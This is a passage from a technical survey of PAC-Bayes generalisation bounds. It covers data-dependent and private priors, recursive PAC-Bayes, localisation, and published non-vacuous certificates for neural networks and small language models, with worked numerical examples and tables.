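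Dziugaite and colleagues report that the average bound is at least about 1.1 without data in the prior and about 0.15 with a prior from the first 24 examples. Their 2020 preprint gives κ = 4, but its formula then yields a lower limit of 0.32 instead of 1.1. Setting κ = 1 yields 1.06 and also makes the bound lowest when the prior uses exactly 24 examples, so the table uses κ = 1, with the preprint's other constants and δ = 0.05. The training error is below one in a million, so β = 1/2 is the best choice and the bound consists almost entirely of the divergence and ln(1/δ).

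| Examples used for the prior | Average KL divergence in nats | Examples left for the error estimate | Average linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 100 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 19.9 | 99 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 95 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 90 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 1.0 | 76 | 0.105 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.61 |

Halving the signal strength raises the figure at 24 examples to 0.154, close to the reported 0.15, and does not change the lower limit of 1.06 without data.

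The top row gives the limit for any prior that does not use the sample, even one built with full knowledge of D. Setting aside a single example for the prior more than halves this limit. At 24 examples, the information rate gain is 0.485 nats per example, while the ln(1/δ) term in the condition is 0.009. Beyond 24 examples, the divergence is small, and each further example in the prior mainly shrinks the denominator.

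### Experiments with neural networks

Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave like this example. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. The posterior Q was a Gaussian centred on the weights after training on all the data. The prior P was a Gaussian centred on the weights from a separate run that used a fraction α of the data. Both runs started from the same random weights and processed the same first batches in the same order.

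When P and Q are Gaussians with the same fixed width, the divergence depends only on the squared distance between their centres. The best centre for P is the average of the final weights over all possible draws of the remaining data. To estimate it, the researchers continued the prior's run on an independent second sample, which an ordinary user would not set aside for this. The second sample made little difference once the fraction α of the data used for the prior reached about 0.4, because the run on that fraction alone then came just as close to the final weights. Most of the variability in SGD seems to arise early in training, as in the linear example.

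An α above zero gave the lowest bound for all three combinations of network and data set. On MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, the best bound on the error of the Gibbs classifier was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound, by Zhou and co-authors. The bound became looser as SGD reached a lower training error, which suggests that late training moves the weights in ways that the prior cannot predict.

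In a further experiment, the researchers minimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly, starting from the learned prior, instead of certifying weights found by SGD. On MNIST, a network with 837,610 parameters had a test error of 0.116 and a bound of 0.303 when the prior used no data. When the prior was learned from 70% of the data, the test error fell to 0.022 and the bound to 0.031. On CIFAR-10, a network with 269,722 parameters had a test error of about 0.20 and a bound of about 0.23. The same kind of network has a test error of about 0.16 with standard training.

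These bounds are tight in large part because the posterior has little left to learn. Errors and bounds kept falling until the prior had about 90% of the data, which leaves 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for the error estimate. If the learner had not used those images, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a classifier with 20% error on them an upper bound of 0.217 on its true error. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who only wants the tightest certificate should train on most of the data and hold out a small part. They pursue PAC-Bayes bounds because a test set only confirms that a classifier generalises, whereas the posterior's divergence from a learned prior gives some information about how stable the training is.

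### Using each example twice

Splitting the data wastes information because the error estimate leaves out the examples in S₁. One remedy is to build a prior P₁ from one half of the data and a posterior Q₁ whose error is measured on the other half, then swap the halves to get P₂ and Q₂. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* attributes this cross-bounding certificate to Zantedeschi and co-authors.

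For the linear bound, each half gets a failure probability of δ/2. Averaging the two inequalities bounds the Gibbs classifier that uses Q₁ and Q₂ equally often. Its error term is the average of the two training errors, and its complexity term is

( KL(Q₁‖P₁) + KL(Q₂‖P₂) + 2·ln(2/δ) ) / (2β(1 − β)n).

With n = 1,000, two divergences of 5 nats, training errors of 0.05 and β = 1/2, this gives a bound of 0.135, compared with 0.132 for a single split into halves. The bound is slightly looser, but every example now contributes to the error estimate and to a prior. The learner can also use the halves to build the rules themselves. In *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, the learner trains the voters on one half and evaluates their weighted vote on the other, which avoids a large fixed list of voters that would loosen the bound.

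Another remedy is to bound the difference between the error of Q and that of a single reference rule. Mhammedi and co-authors proposed in 2019 to use S₁ to choose this rule as well as the prior. The error of Q is the reference rule's error plus this difference. Bounding the reference rule's error needs no KL term because the rule is fixed before S₂ is used. The difference varies little from example to example when Q and the rule mostly err on the same examples, so a bound that takes the variance into account can be tight. Both estimates still use only S₂.

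Recursive PAC-Bayes removes that restriction. Wu and colleagues compare Q with the learned prior P itself, scaled down by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γ·L(P) ] + γ·L(P).

The distribution P is a prior for Q, but it is also a posterior relative to an original prior P₀ that used no data. The ordinary theorem therefore bounds L(P) by its training error on all of S, including S₁, with a divergence of KL(P‖P₀). S₂ is needed only to bound the bracketed excess, for which P is a valid prior. The user can apply the same step to P by splitting S₁ again, and repeat it for as many rounds as the data allow. Seldin, who co-developed the method, compares the older procedure to a leaky pipeline, because with each new prior it discards the information about how much data supported the previous one.

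For a single example and two rules h from Q and h′ from P, the excess is the loss of h minus γ times the loss of h′. It takes the values −γ, 0, 1 − γ and 1. The small kl bound is loose for such a variable because it does not take advantage of small variance. Wu and colleagues therefore write the variable as a weighted sum of three binary variables and apply the small kl bound to each. This adds ln 3 to the numerator, and dividing δ among T rounds adds ln T. The user must choose γ without the examples that estimate the excess. Wu and colleagues used 1/2 throughout.

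The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing. With eight rounds, the first used only 469 images and the last 30,000.

| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior without data | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Prior and reference rule from half the data | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
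| Recursion with 2 rounds | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursion with 8 rounds | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two rounds, recursion gives a better classifier than the reference rule but a looser bound, because half of the weak bound on the early prior carries over. Each further round halves that contribution. After eight rounds on MNIST, the bound of 0.158 consists of 0.074 from the last round's excess term and half of the previous bound of 0.166. If the excess term stayed at 0.074, further rounds would lower the bound only to 0.148.

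The comparison is fair within this setup, since all methods used similar networks and training, but it doesn't show that recursion gives the best bounds available. The best classifier in the table still misclassifies about one digit in ten, whereas Dziugaite and colleagues had certified an error of at most 0.031 on the same digits with a plain data split. The experiments don't show how much recursion would add to a setup that already works well.

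### Priors that depend on the distribution

Other methods use all of S for the error estimate and choose a prior that depends on D. The user cannot compute such a prior, but may be able to bound the divergence from it. Catoni introduced this technique, called localisation. The proof replaces a broad prior P₀ with one that weights each rule h in proportion to P₀(h)·exp(−b·L(h)), where L(h) is the true error of h.

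A localised prior can greatly reduce the KL divergence. When n = 1,000, Alquier's Gaussian posterior, with standard deviation σ/√n, has a divergence of just under 3 nats per parameter from a prior with standard deviation σ. If the true loss is quadratic around its minimum and P₀ is very wide, a localised prior with half the inverse temperature of the Gibbs posterior is only √2 times as wide as the posterior, and the difference in width adds 0.10 nats per parameter. The distance between the centres adds a further term, which is small if the training errors are close to the true ones.

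The cost appears when the user has to replace the unknown quantities. The divergence of Q from the localised prior is

KL(Q‖P₀) + b·L(Q) + ln Z_b,

where Z_b is the P₀-average of exp(−b·L(h)). The term b·L(Q) contains the error that the bound is meant to limit, so it moves to the left-hand side. At β = 1/2 and b = n/4, this doubles everything that remains on the right. A further PAC-Bayes inequality, with its own share of δ, replaces Z_b with a similar average of training errors. *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) uses such a pair of a localised prior and its empirical stand-in to study regression, and *Convergence of Statistical Estimators via Mutual Information Bounds* (2024) applies localisation to the accuracy of statistical estimates.

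Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor found a version for Gibbs posteriors that leaves nothing to estimate. Let Q be proportional to P₀(h)·exp(−τ·L_S(h)), and let the prior P_D be the same distribution with the true error L(h) in place of L_S(h). The normalising constants cancel in the sum of the two divergences, which leaves

KL(Q‖P_D) + KL(P_D‖Q) = τ·( gap of Q − gap of P_D ),

where the gap of a distribution is its true error minus its training error. The small kl bound with prior P_D, combined with Pinsker's inequality, limits both gaps on the same event. With ℓ = ln(2√n/δ), the gap of Q is at most √((KL(Q‖P_D) + ℓ)/(2n)) and that of P_D is at least −√(ℓ/(2n)). Solving for the divergence gives

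KL(Q‖P_D) ≤ τ·√(2ℓ/n) + τ²/(2n).

The right side does not contain D or the number of parameters. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 17 nats at τ = 100, where each training mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 10%. At τ = 1,000, which corresponds to β = 1/2, it is about 620 nats, too many for a useful bound.

Dziugaite and Roy explain why this approach fails for neural networks. The bound is the same for every data distribution D, so it must also hold for random labels. At the values of τ that networks need, posteriors overfit random labels but not real ones, so the bound is vacuous for both.

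### Private and stable priors

Dziugaite and Roy let the prior depend on the whole sample, but only weakly. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Dwork and co-authors had proved that the output of a private algorithm is almost independent of its data in the following sense. Apart from a leftover probability of δ/2, any event that involves both the sample and the output is at most e^k times as likely as it would be with an independent sample, where

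k = ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(4/δ)/2).

A user who wants a total failure probability of δ can therefore apply the small kl bound with failure probability (δ/2)·e^(−k). This adds k + ln 2 nats to the numerator, and the bound then holds for a prior that an ε-private algorithm computed from S.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty k is 9.7 nats at ε = 0.1 and 547 nats at ε = 1, so only very private priors keep it small. One way to get such a prior is to draw a single rule from a Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature τ and centre P on it. With losses between 0 and 1, the draw is (2τ/n)-private. At ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, τ is 50 and each training mistake reduces a rule's weight by only 5%, so the data have little effect on the prior. More data allows a larger τ. With 60,000 examples, τ = 600 gives a k of about 19 nats, which is negligible when divided by 60,000.

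In practice, nobody can draw exactly from the Gibbs distribution of a neural network. Dziugaite and Roy prove that the prior's centre does not have to be private, as long as it is close in Wasserstein distance to a private one. This lets them approximate the draw with Langevin dynamics. Their bounds were sometimes informative where other distribution-dependent bounds were vacuous, but they rely on an assumption about how close the training run came to the Gibbs distribution, which cannot be checked from the data.

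Differential privacy is one form of stability. The general theorem of Rivasplata and co-authors, which the previous section used for the memoriser, holds for any prior P_S that depends on the sample, with an added penalty of ln ξ nats. A Gibbs prior with inverse temperature τ gives no rule more than e^τ times its weight under P₀, so ln ξ is at most τ. At τ = 50 this crude limit gives a penalty of 50 nats, and a sharper limit requires a proof that the prior changes little when one example changes.

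### Priors that have seen a larger sample

A prior may also depend on a larger set of examples that contains S, provided it doesn't depend on which of them are in S. Suppose 2n examples are grouped into n pairs, and a fair coin toss for each pair picks the training example. The prior may depend on all 2n examples but not on the coin tosses. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) prove bounds of this kind in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*. Hellström and Durisi evaluate similar bounds on the two image collections above in *Data-Dependent PAC-Bayesian Bounds in the Random-Subset Setting*.

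This removes an obstacle that no ordinary prior can overcome. Suppose each rule predicts rain below some pressure threshold. If the prior is continuous, a learner that picks a single threshold has an infinite divergence. But 2,000 different pressures allow only 2,001 ways of placing a threshold among them, so a prior that is uniform over those positions gives any learned threshold a divergence of ln 2,001, or 7.6 nats. Grünwald and colleagues use this approach to obtain useful bounds for general Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) classes, for which standard PAC-Bayes bounds are provably uninformative.

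A proof can assume the extra n examples, but they are hard to obtain in practice. To compute the prior, a user needs another labelled sample as large as S, or at least its inputs. A user who also has the labels could measure the classifier's error on the extra examples directly, without needing a divergence term.

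## What the bounds certify for neural networks, and what they leave unexplained

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy published what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for trained neural networks with more parameters than training examples. Older Vapnik–Chervonenkis bounds require about as many examples as parameters, and on MNIST they are vacuous once the first layer has 72 units. Older bounds based on the size of the weights also exceeded 1 for networks trained by SGD.

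### Certificates from 2017 to 2026

Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. They measured how much noise each weight could tolerate and set the width of the posterior accordingly. In a large network, almost every weight tolerates a lot of noise on its own, so measuring the weights one at a time gives little information about how much noise they all tolerate together.

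Dziugaite and Roy therefore used gradient descent to choose the noise. They started with a Gaussian around the weights that SGD had found, with a separate width for each weight, and adjusted its centre and widths to make the bound as low as possible. The zero-one loss gives no useful gradient, so they trained on a logistic loss that upper-bounds it. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights.

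On a two-class version of MNIST, the PAC-Bayes bounds on the error of various architectures fell between 16% and 22%, while held-out data gave an upper bound of about 3%. By a rough calculation, if the Gibbs classifier has a training error of 0.03 on 60,000 examples, the small kl bound reaches 0.16 when the KL divergence is about 5,300 nats.

Another approach uses the Occam bound, with prior weights that favour short descriptions. Zhou and co-authors (2019) compressed trained networks and obtained a bound of 46% for a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. At zero training error, the small kl bound reaches 46% only if the description is at most about 6.7 kilobytes. Lotfi and co-authors (2022) trained networks inside a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounded the result coarsely. They obtained a bound of 11.6% on MNIST, for which the same calculation gives a limit of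 about 1.3 kilobytes. Their bounds on photographs were 58.2% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 94.6% for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, where random guessing has an error of 99%.

Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors (2021) returned to Gaussian weights and trained by minimising the bound, but first learned the prior from part of the data. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting certificates. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) applies the same training method to a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects most of the older figures in the next table. The confidence levels differ slightly between rows, and the test error given for Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors is that of the network at the prior's centre.

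| Work | Network and data | Prior | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | 600 hidden units, two-class MNIST | Random starting weights | 2.5% | 17% |
| Zhou and co-authors, 2019 | LeNet-5, MNIST | Short descriptions | 1% | 46% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | Convolutional, MNIST | Half the data | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, 2021 | 15 layers, CIFAR-10 | 70% of the data | 14.9% | 16.7% |
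| Lotfi and co-authors, 2022 | LeNet-5, MNIST | Short descriptions | 1% | 11.6% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | Convolutional, MNIST | 20% of the data | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, 2026 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60% or 70% of the data | 11.3% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the prior from data. The divergences in the last two rows are 4.7 and 1.6 nats, compared with thousands for a prior at the starting weights. On CIFAR-10 the divergence is much smaller than the term ln(2√n/δ), which is about 10 nats at the δ = 0.01 used by Bazinet and colleagues.

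Compression behaves the same way after pretraining. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained the ResNet-18 on half the data and described only the later change to the weights. The description took about 30 bytes, and the bound was 20.2%. They note that the bound favoured descriptions so short that the network improved little, if at all, after pretraining.

Language models add a problem because their usual training objective, cross-entropy, is unbounded. Lotfi and co-authors (2024) bounded it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction, so that no probability comes too close to zero. With a mixing weight of 0.001 and ten classes, the loss cannot exceed ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the maximum would be 17.7 nats, and the complexity term grows in proportion to the maximum loss. To keep the model's description short, they trained only a low-rank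 correction to the weight matrices, inside a random subspace.

Bazinet and colleagues applied this compression to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and to the smaller DistilBERT, both trained to classify product reviews as positive or negative. They used a Huber loss with a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152, which is 84% of the maximum. These guarantees also assume that the reviews were not in either model's pretraining text.

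### The leftover examples as a test set

When a learner fits the prior on part of the data, the remaining examples could also serve as a test set for the network at the prior's centre. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared the resulting test-set bounds with 14 PAC-Bayes certificates published by Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors, all at 96.5% confidence. The test-set bound was tighter in 13 cases. Five of the 14 appear below.

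| Data and network | Examples left over | Error of the prior's centre | Test bound | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 30,000 | 0.0202 | 0.0224 | 0.0279 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 30,000 | 0.0104 | 0.0120 | 0.0155 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 50% for the prior | 30,000 | 0.1688 | 0.1744 | 0.1954 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 18,000 | 0.1490 | 0.1560 | 0.1667 |
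| Electricity | 18,124 | 0.2210 | 0.2290 | 0.2230 |

Part of the difference would remain even if the posterior equalled the prior. The test bound includes the term ln(1/δ), which is 3.4 nats here, while the small kl bound includes ln(2√n/δ), which is 9.2 nats. For the convolutional network on MNIST, a posterior with the same error as the prior's centre and a divergence of zero would have a limit of 0.0131 instead of 0.0120. With Gaussian weights, the average training error also can't be computed exactly, so users estimate it from random draws, and the uncertainty in that estimate loosens the bound further.

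Holding out a test set leaves fewer examples for training. This is an argument for PAC-Bayes bounds only when the prior uses no data, because the learned priors in the table leave fewer examples for the error estimate.

The other defence is that a bound can help explain why a network's error is low, while a test set only measures the error. Dziugaite and Roy wanted an explanation, and their working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if they are surrounded by a large volume of nearly equally good ones. A non-vacuous bound from an untrained prior is evidence that such a volume exists. The evidence is partial, because it accounts for some generalisation but not for the gap between the 17% bound and the 3% test error.

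Held-out data can also reveal structure. Göring and colleagues train a network on four fifths of the data and classify the remaining images by a vote among their nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound on the error of the network trained on all the data adds the error rate of this vote, how often the vote and the network disagree, and how often the networks trained on four fifths and on all of the data disagree. For a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10, these rates are 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With corrections for confidence, they give a bound of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%.

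The breakdown led Göring and colleagues to add a penalty that pushes images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. Networks trained with it still fitted nearly all their training images, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the neighbour vote got worse. The certificate behind this finding contains no KL divergence, so explanatory value is not unique to PAC-Bayes bounds.

### From the randomised network to the trained one

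The Gaussian certificates in the first table cover the Gibbs classifier, but people deploy the network at the centre of the posterior, which can behave quite differently. In an experiment by Göring and colleagues, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. A narrower posterior would reduce this loss of accuracy but increase the KL divergence.

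Bazinet and colleagues use unlabelled data to turn a bound on the randomised network into a bound on the trained one. The trained network can err on an example only if the randomised network errs there or the two disagree. Its true error is therefore at most the PAC-Bayes bound plus an upper bound on the rate of disagreement, which can be computed without labels. This raised the bound from 2.3% to 4.8% on MNIST and from 14.0% to 28.1% on CIFAR-10, where the trained ResNet-18 had a test error of 5.8%. The randomised network had an error of 11.3%, so the two must disagree on at least 5.5% of images, and much of the increase was unavoidable. With the same method, training on a random subset of the data and testing on the rest gave a bound of 17.4%.

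An older method uses margins. The margin of an example is the score of its correct label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose that with probability at least 1/2, a random change to the weights moves every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Keep only those changes. A difference between two scores then moves by less than γ/2, so if the centre misclassifies an example, every remaining network has a margin below γ/2 there. Conversely, a remaining network has a training margin below γ/2 only where the centre's margin is below γ. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, state the resulting bound on the true error of the centre:

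(share of training examples with margin at most γ) + 4·√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) ).

The constants make the bound loose. With the running example's n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and divergence of 20 nats, the second term alone is 0.71.

Most work in this line uses a Gaussian with the same width in every direction and controls the scores through the norms of the weight matrices. The allowed noise then shrinks as the product of these norms over all layers grows. Yi and colleagues let the widths differ according to how strongly each weight affects the output, and prove bounds comparable to or tighter than the earlier ones. Norm-based bounds can still be too large to be useful. Bazinet and colleagues computed a recent one, by Galanti and co-authors, for their trained network on MNIST and got about 3 million, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

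*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* replaces the margin condition with an exact identity. The true loss of the centre equals the true loss of the Gibbs classifier, which a PAC-Bayes bound limits, plus the difference between the two, called the Jensen gap. This gap is unknown on the distribution D, but the learner can measure it on the sample. Moving to the centre therefore increases the difference between true and training loss only by as much as the true Jensen gap exceeds the one on the sample. If the loss is convex in the weights, the centre's loss is never higher than the average, so the Gibbs bound also covers the centre, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

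To limit the penalty for all centres within a fixed radius, the theorem assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the network's scores and that noise of width σ changes the expected loss on any example by at most σ²B. One term of the penalty is then 8σ²B·√(2·ln(8/δ)/n). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.8σ²B, or 0.008 when σ²B = 0.01. A second term grows with the radius and with how sensitive the scores on the sample are to the weights. Both terms shrink as n grows, whereas one earlier margin method leaves a remainder that does not shrink with more data.

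The zero-one loss is not smooth, so a user who wants to bound the error rate has to choose a smooth loss that lies above the zero-one loss. The second term also contains an unspecified absolute constant. The result shows how the penalty depends on the flatness of the loss around the centre, but it has not yet produced a certificate to compare with those in the tables.

### Easy problems without a good prior

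For some problems, the KL divergence is enormous even though learning is easy. If some threshold makes no errors, a few dozen examples are enough to learn a good threshold for the earlier rule that predicts rain when the pressure is below a threshold. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* analyzes such rules using a uniform prior over thresholds, with measurements scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All thresholds between two neighbouring sample points fit the sample equally well, so the learner can spread Q evenly over that interval. With 1,000 evenly distributed inputs, the points on either side of the true threshold are typically about 0.002 apart. The divergence is then 6.2 nats, and the linear bound at β = 1/2 is 0.018.

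An unfavourable distribution ruins this. Take any prior P and cut the line into K pieces. At least one piece has prior mass of at most 1/K. Let half of all inputs fall at the left end of that piece, with one label, and half at the right end, with the other. A threshold outside the piece gives both ends the same label and errs half the time. A posterior with a true error of at most 1/8 therefore has at least three quarters of its weight inside the piece, and the data-processing inequality gives

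KL(Q‖P) ≥ kl(3/4‖1/K) ≥ (3/4)·ln K − ln 2.

K can be as large as we like, so the divergence has no upper limit, although two examples with different labels are enough to learn the task.

In this argument the distribution is chosen to make the bound large for one particular prior, and a user who knew the distribution could pick a better one. Livni and Moran (2020) prove a stronger result in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*. For any algorithm that learns thresholds on a line, there is a distribution that some threshold classifies perfectly but for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. This distribution depends on the algorithm, and the bound is large for every choice of prior.

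Their proof uses Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that every large enough structure must contain. Any sufficiently large set of points on the line contains a large subset on which the algorithm's behaviour depends almost entirely on the order of the sample points, not on their positions. To predict well on this subset, the algorithm must put noticeable weight near wherever the labels change in the sample. The subset has too many possible places for this change for a single prior to give each of them enough mass.

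According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, reviewers objected that the paper used a loose PAC-Bayes bound, and the authors replied that Seeger's tighter bound can fail as well. The argument above supports the reply, since any bound that increases without limit in KL(Q‖P) fails when the divergence is unlimited. The theorem is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the divergence is large for distributions found in practice. For thresholds, the priors described earlier that depend on 2n inputs avoid the problem entirely.

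The bounds fail for a simpler reason when a deterministic algorithm has continuous outputs. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) considers a learner that estimates the mean μ of a Gaussian with variance 1 by averaging n draws. The loss is the squared distance between the estimate and a fresh draw, capped at 1. The posterior is a point mass on the sample average, so the KL divergence is infinite for every prior, even though the estimate is accurate.

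One approach divides the sample into blocks and computes one divergence for each. For block j, let Q_j be the distribution of the estimate when the examples in that block are fixed and all the others are drawn afresh. With more than one block, Q_j is a proper Gaussian and its divergence is finite. For losses between 0 and 1, the small kl between the training loss and the true loss, both averaged over samples, is at most 1/n times the sum over blocks of the average KL(Q_j‖P).

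In the example, smaller blocks tighten the bound only when the prior is close to the best one, which is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1/n. With that prior, n = 1,000 and one example in each block, the divergences add up to 0.5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average gap to 0.016. With two blocks, the sum is 0.69 nats. But μ is the quantity the learner wants to estimate. If the prior is instead a Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean happens to equal μ, each single-example block has a divergence of about 3 nats, and the thousand blocks together give a vacuous bound. Two blocks of 500 give a total of 6.6 nats, which limits the gap to 0.057.

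The block bound limits an average over samples, so it cannot certify one classifier trained on one sample. Frey and colleagues prove that this restriction is largely unavoidable, because a version that holds with probability 1 − δ and depends on δ only through its logarithm cannot in general shrink faster than 1/ln n, even when the average bound shrinks like 1/√n.

### What a small KL term explains

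For a fixed β, the lowest value of the linear bound depends on the data only through Z, the prior average of exp(−c·n·L_S(h)). Two problems whose training errors have the same distribution under the prior therefore have the same best bound, even if their classifiers differ in form or number of parameters. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove this for nearly all PAC-Bayes bounds that combine the average training error with a divergence.

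If a prior gives the same distribution of training errors on the real labels as on labels assigned by coin toss, the bound for the real labels is vacuous. This is because the bound for the coin-toss labels must be vacuous, except with probability at most δ. A useful bound therefore requires a prior that already gives more weight to rules that fit the real data. On this view, the KL term measures how well the user chose the prior, and the theorem does not explain why that choice was good.

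Picard-Weibel and colleagues also calculate how much prior mass a good bound needs. Suppose we want Catoni's additive bound to be at most 1.5% with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035. Even with the best λ and no training mistakes, the KL divergence can be at most 2n·0.015² − ln(1/δ), or 27 − 3.4 = 23.6 nats. The prior must then put a mass of at least about 5 × 10^(−11) on rules that make no training mistakes. Their theorem also covers rules that do make mistakes, and it requires a mass of at least 5.3 × 10^(−12) on rules with a training error below 1.65%.

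These numbers are not as small as they look. A prior that already sorts the digits perfectly into 20 equal groups, two for each digit, but labels each group at random would produce the right labelling with probability 10^(−20), which is far too small.

The required prior mass depends strongly on the bound, however. The additive bound is loose for rare errors, as Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge. Under the small kl bound, a posterior with no training mistakes could have a divergence of almost 900 nats and still certify an error of 1.5%, so a prior mass of about 10^(−390) would be enough. If the good rules have a training error of 1%, the divergence can be at most 48 nats, which requires a mass of about 10^(−21). The prior must still give the good rules enough mass, but the threshold of 10^(−11) does not hold for every bound.

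The argument is most damaging for priors learned from data. Pérez-Ortiz and co-authors were puzzled that the divergence did not grow, and sometimes fell, as their networks got larger. Picard-Weibel and colleagues explain this by the quality of the prior. A larger network trained on the first part of the data already has a lower error on the second part, so there is less to gain from moving the posterior away from the prior, and it moves less far. The small divergence then reflects a prior that already generalised, which the remaining data establish in the same way as a test set would.

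For an untrained prior, the same reasoning leaves more to explain. The KL divergence between a prior centred on the random starting weights and a posterior over networks that classify digits well is a few thousand nats. A perfect fit to random two-class labels would need far more on average, 60,000 × ln 2 or about 41,600 nats. The measured divergence depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the digits together. The posterior also isn't always a copy of the prior. In an example by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, two equally weighted rules have training errors of 0 and 1/2 on 500 examples. The prior's average error is 0.25, while the Gibbs posterior has an error bound of 0.062. They also grant that a prior favouring compressible networks expresses a real hypothesis about generalisation, but they credit any insight to the compression idea rather than the PAC-Bayes theorem.

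Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, ask what could justify any prior. They start from a No Free Lunch theorem, which follows from counting. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, and a learner has seen that 4, 8 and 11 map to themselves. There are 19^16 functions that agree with these observations, and each possible value at 0 occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. A learner who considers all functions equally likely therefore predicts unseen values no better than chance.

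Most people would guess that every number maps to itself, a rule in the class of straight lines. The cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, computed modulo 19, also fits the three observations, but it predicts 9 at zero. It belongs to the class of cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Both classes have 361 members, so the union bound adds ln 361, or 5.9 nats, for either one, and class size gives no reason to prefer the first rule. The bound limits the gap between training and true error in both classes, but it cannot predict which class will have a low training error on the next problem.

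Learning from past experience which classes tend to work is itself a learning problem, so the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that some bias must come from outside the data. Their candidate is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all computer programs and gives shorter ones more weight. They measure length relative to the information a learner already has, so a program counts as short if the learner can easily obtain it. Another predictor can then outperform Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains information about the data.

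PAC-Bayes theory can accommodate much of this. On the many distributions where no learner succeeds, the bound is vacuous, and the theorem does not guarantee low training error. Once the data are in, the user can tell from the computed bound whether the prior suited the problem, without needing a reason to expect that it would. The two approaches also share a prior, since the compression bounds of Lotfi et al. (2022) weight each network by the length of its shortest description, which a user can bound from above with any compressed file of the network.

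Researchers disagree about whether Solomonoff induction supplies the missing justification. No program can compute it, and Ebtekar and colleagues name several philosophers and computer scientists who reject it as an ideal standard. They also concede that description length depends on the language, and that a suitable language can spread the universal weights in any way over sequences of a given finite length. So for a sample of 1,000 examples, the preference for short programs has no definite meaning until someone fixes the language. A PAC-Bayes user, who has to choose P before seeing the data, faces the same choice.
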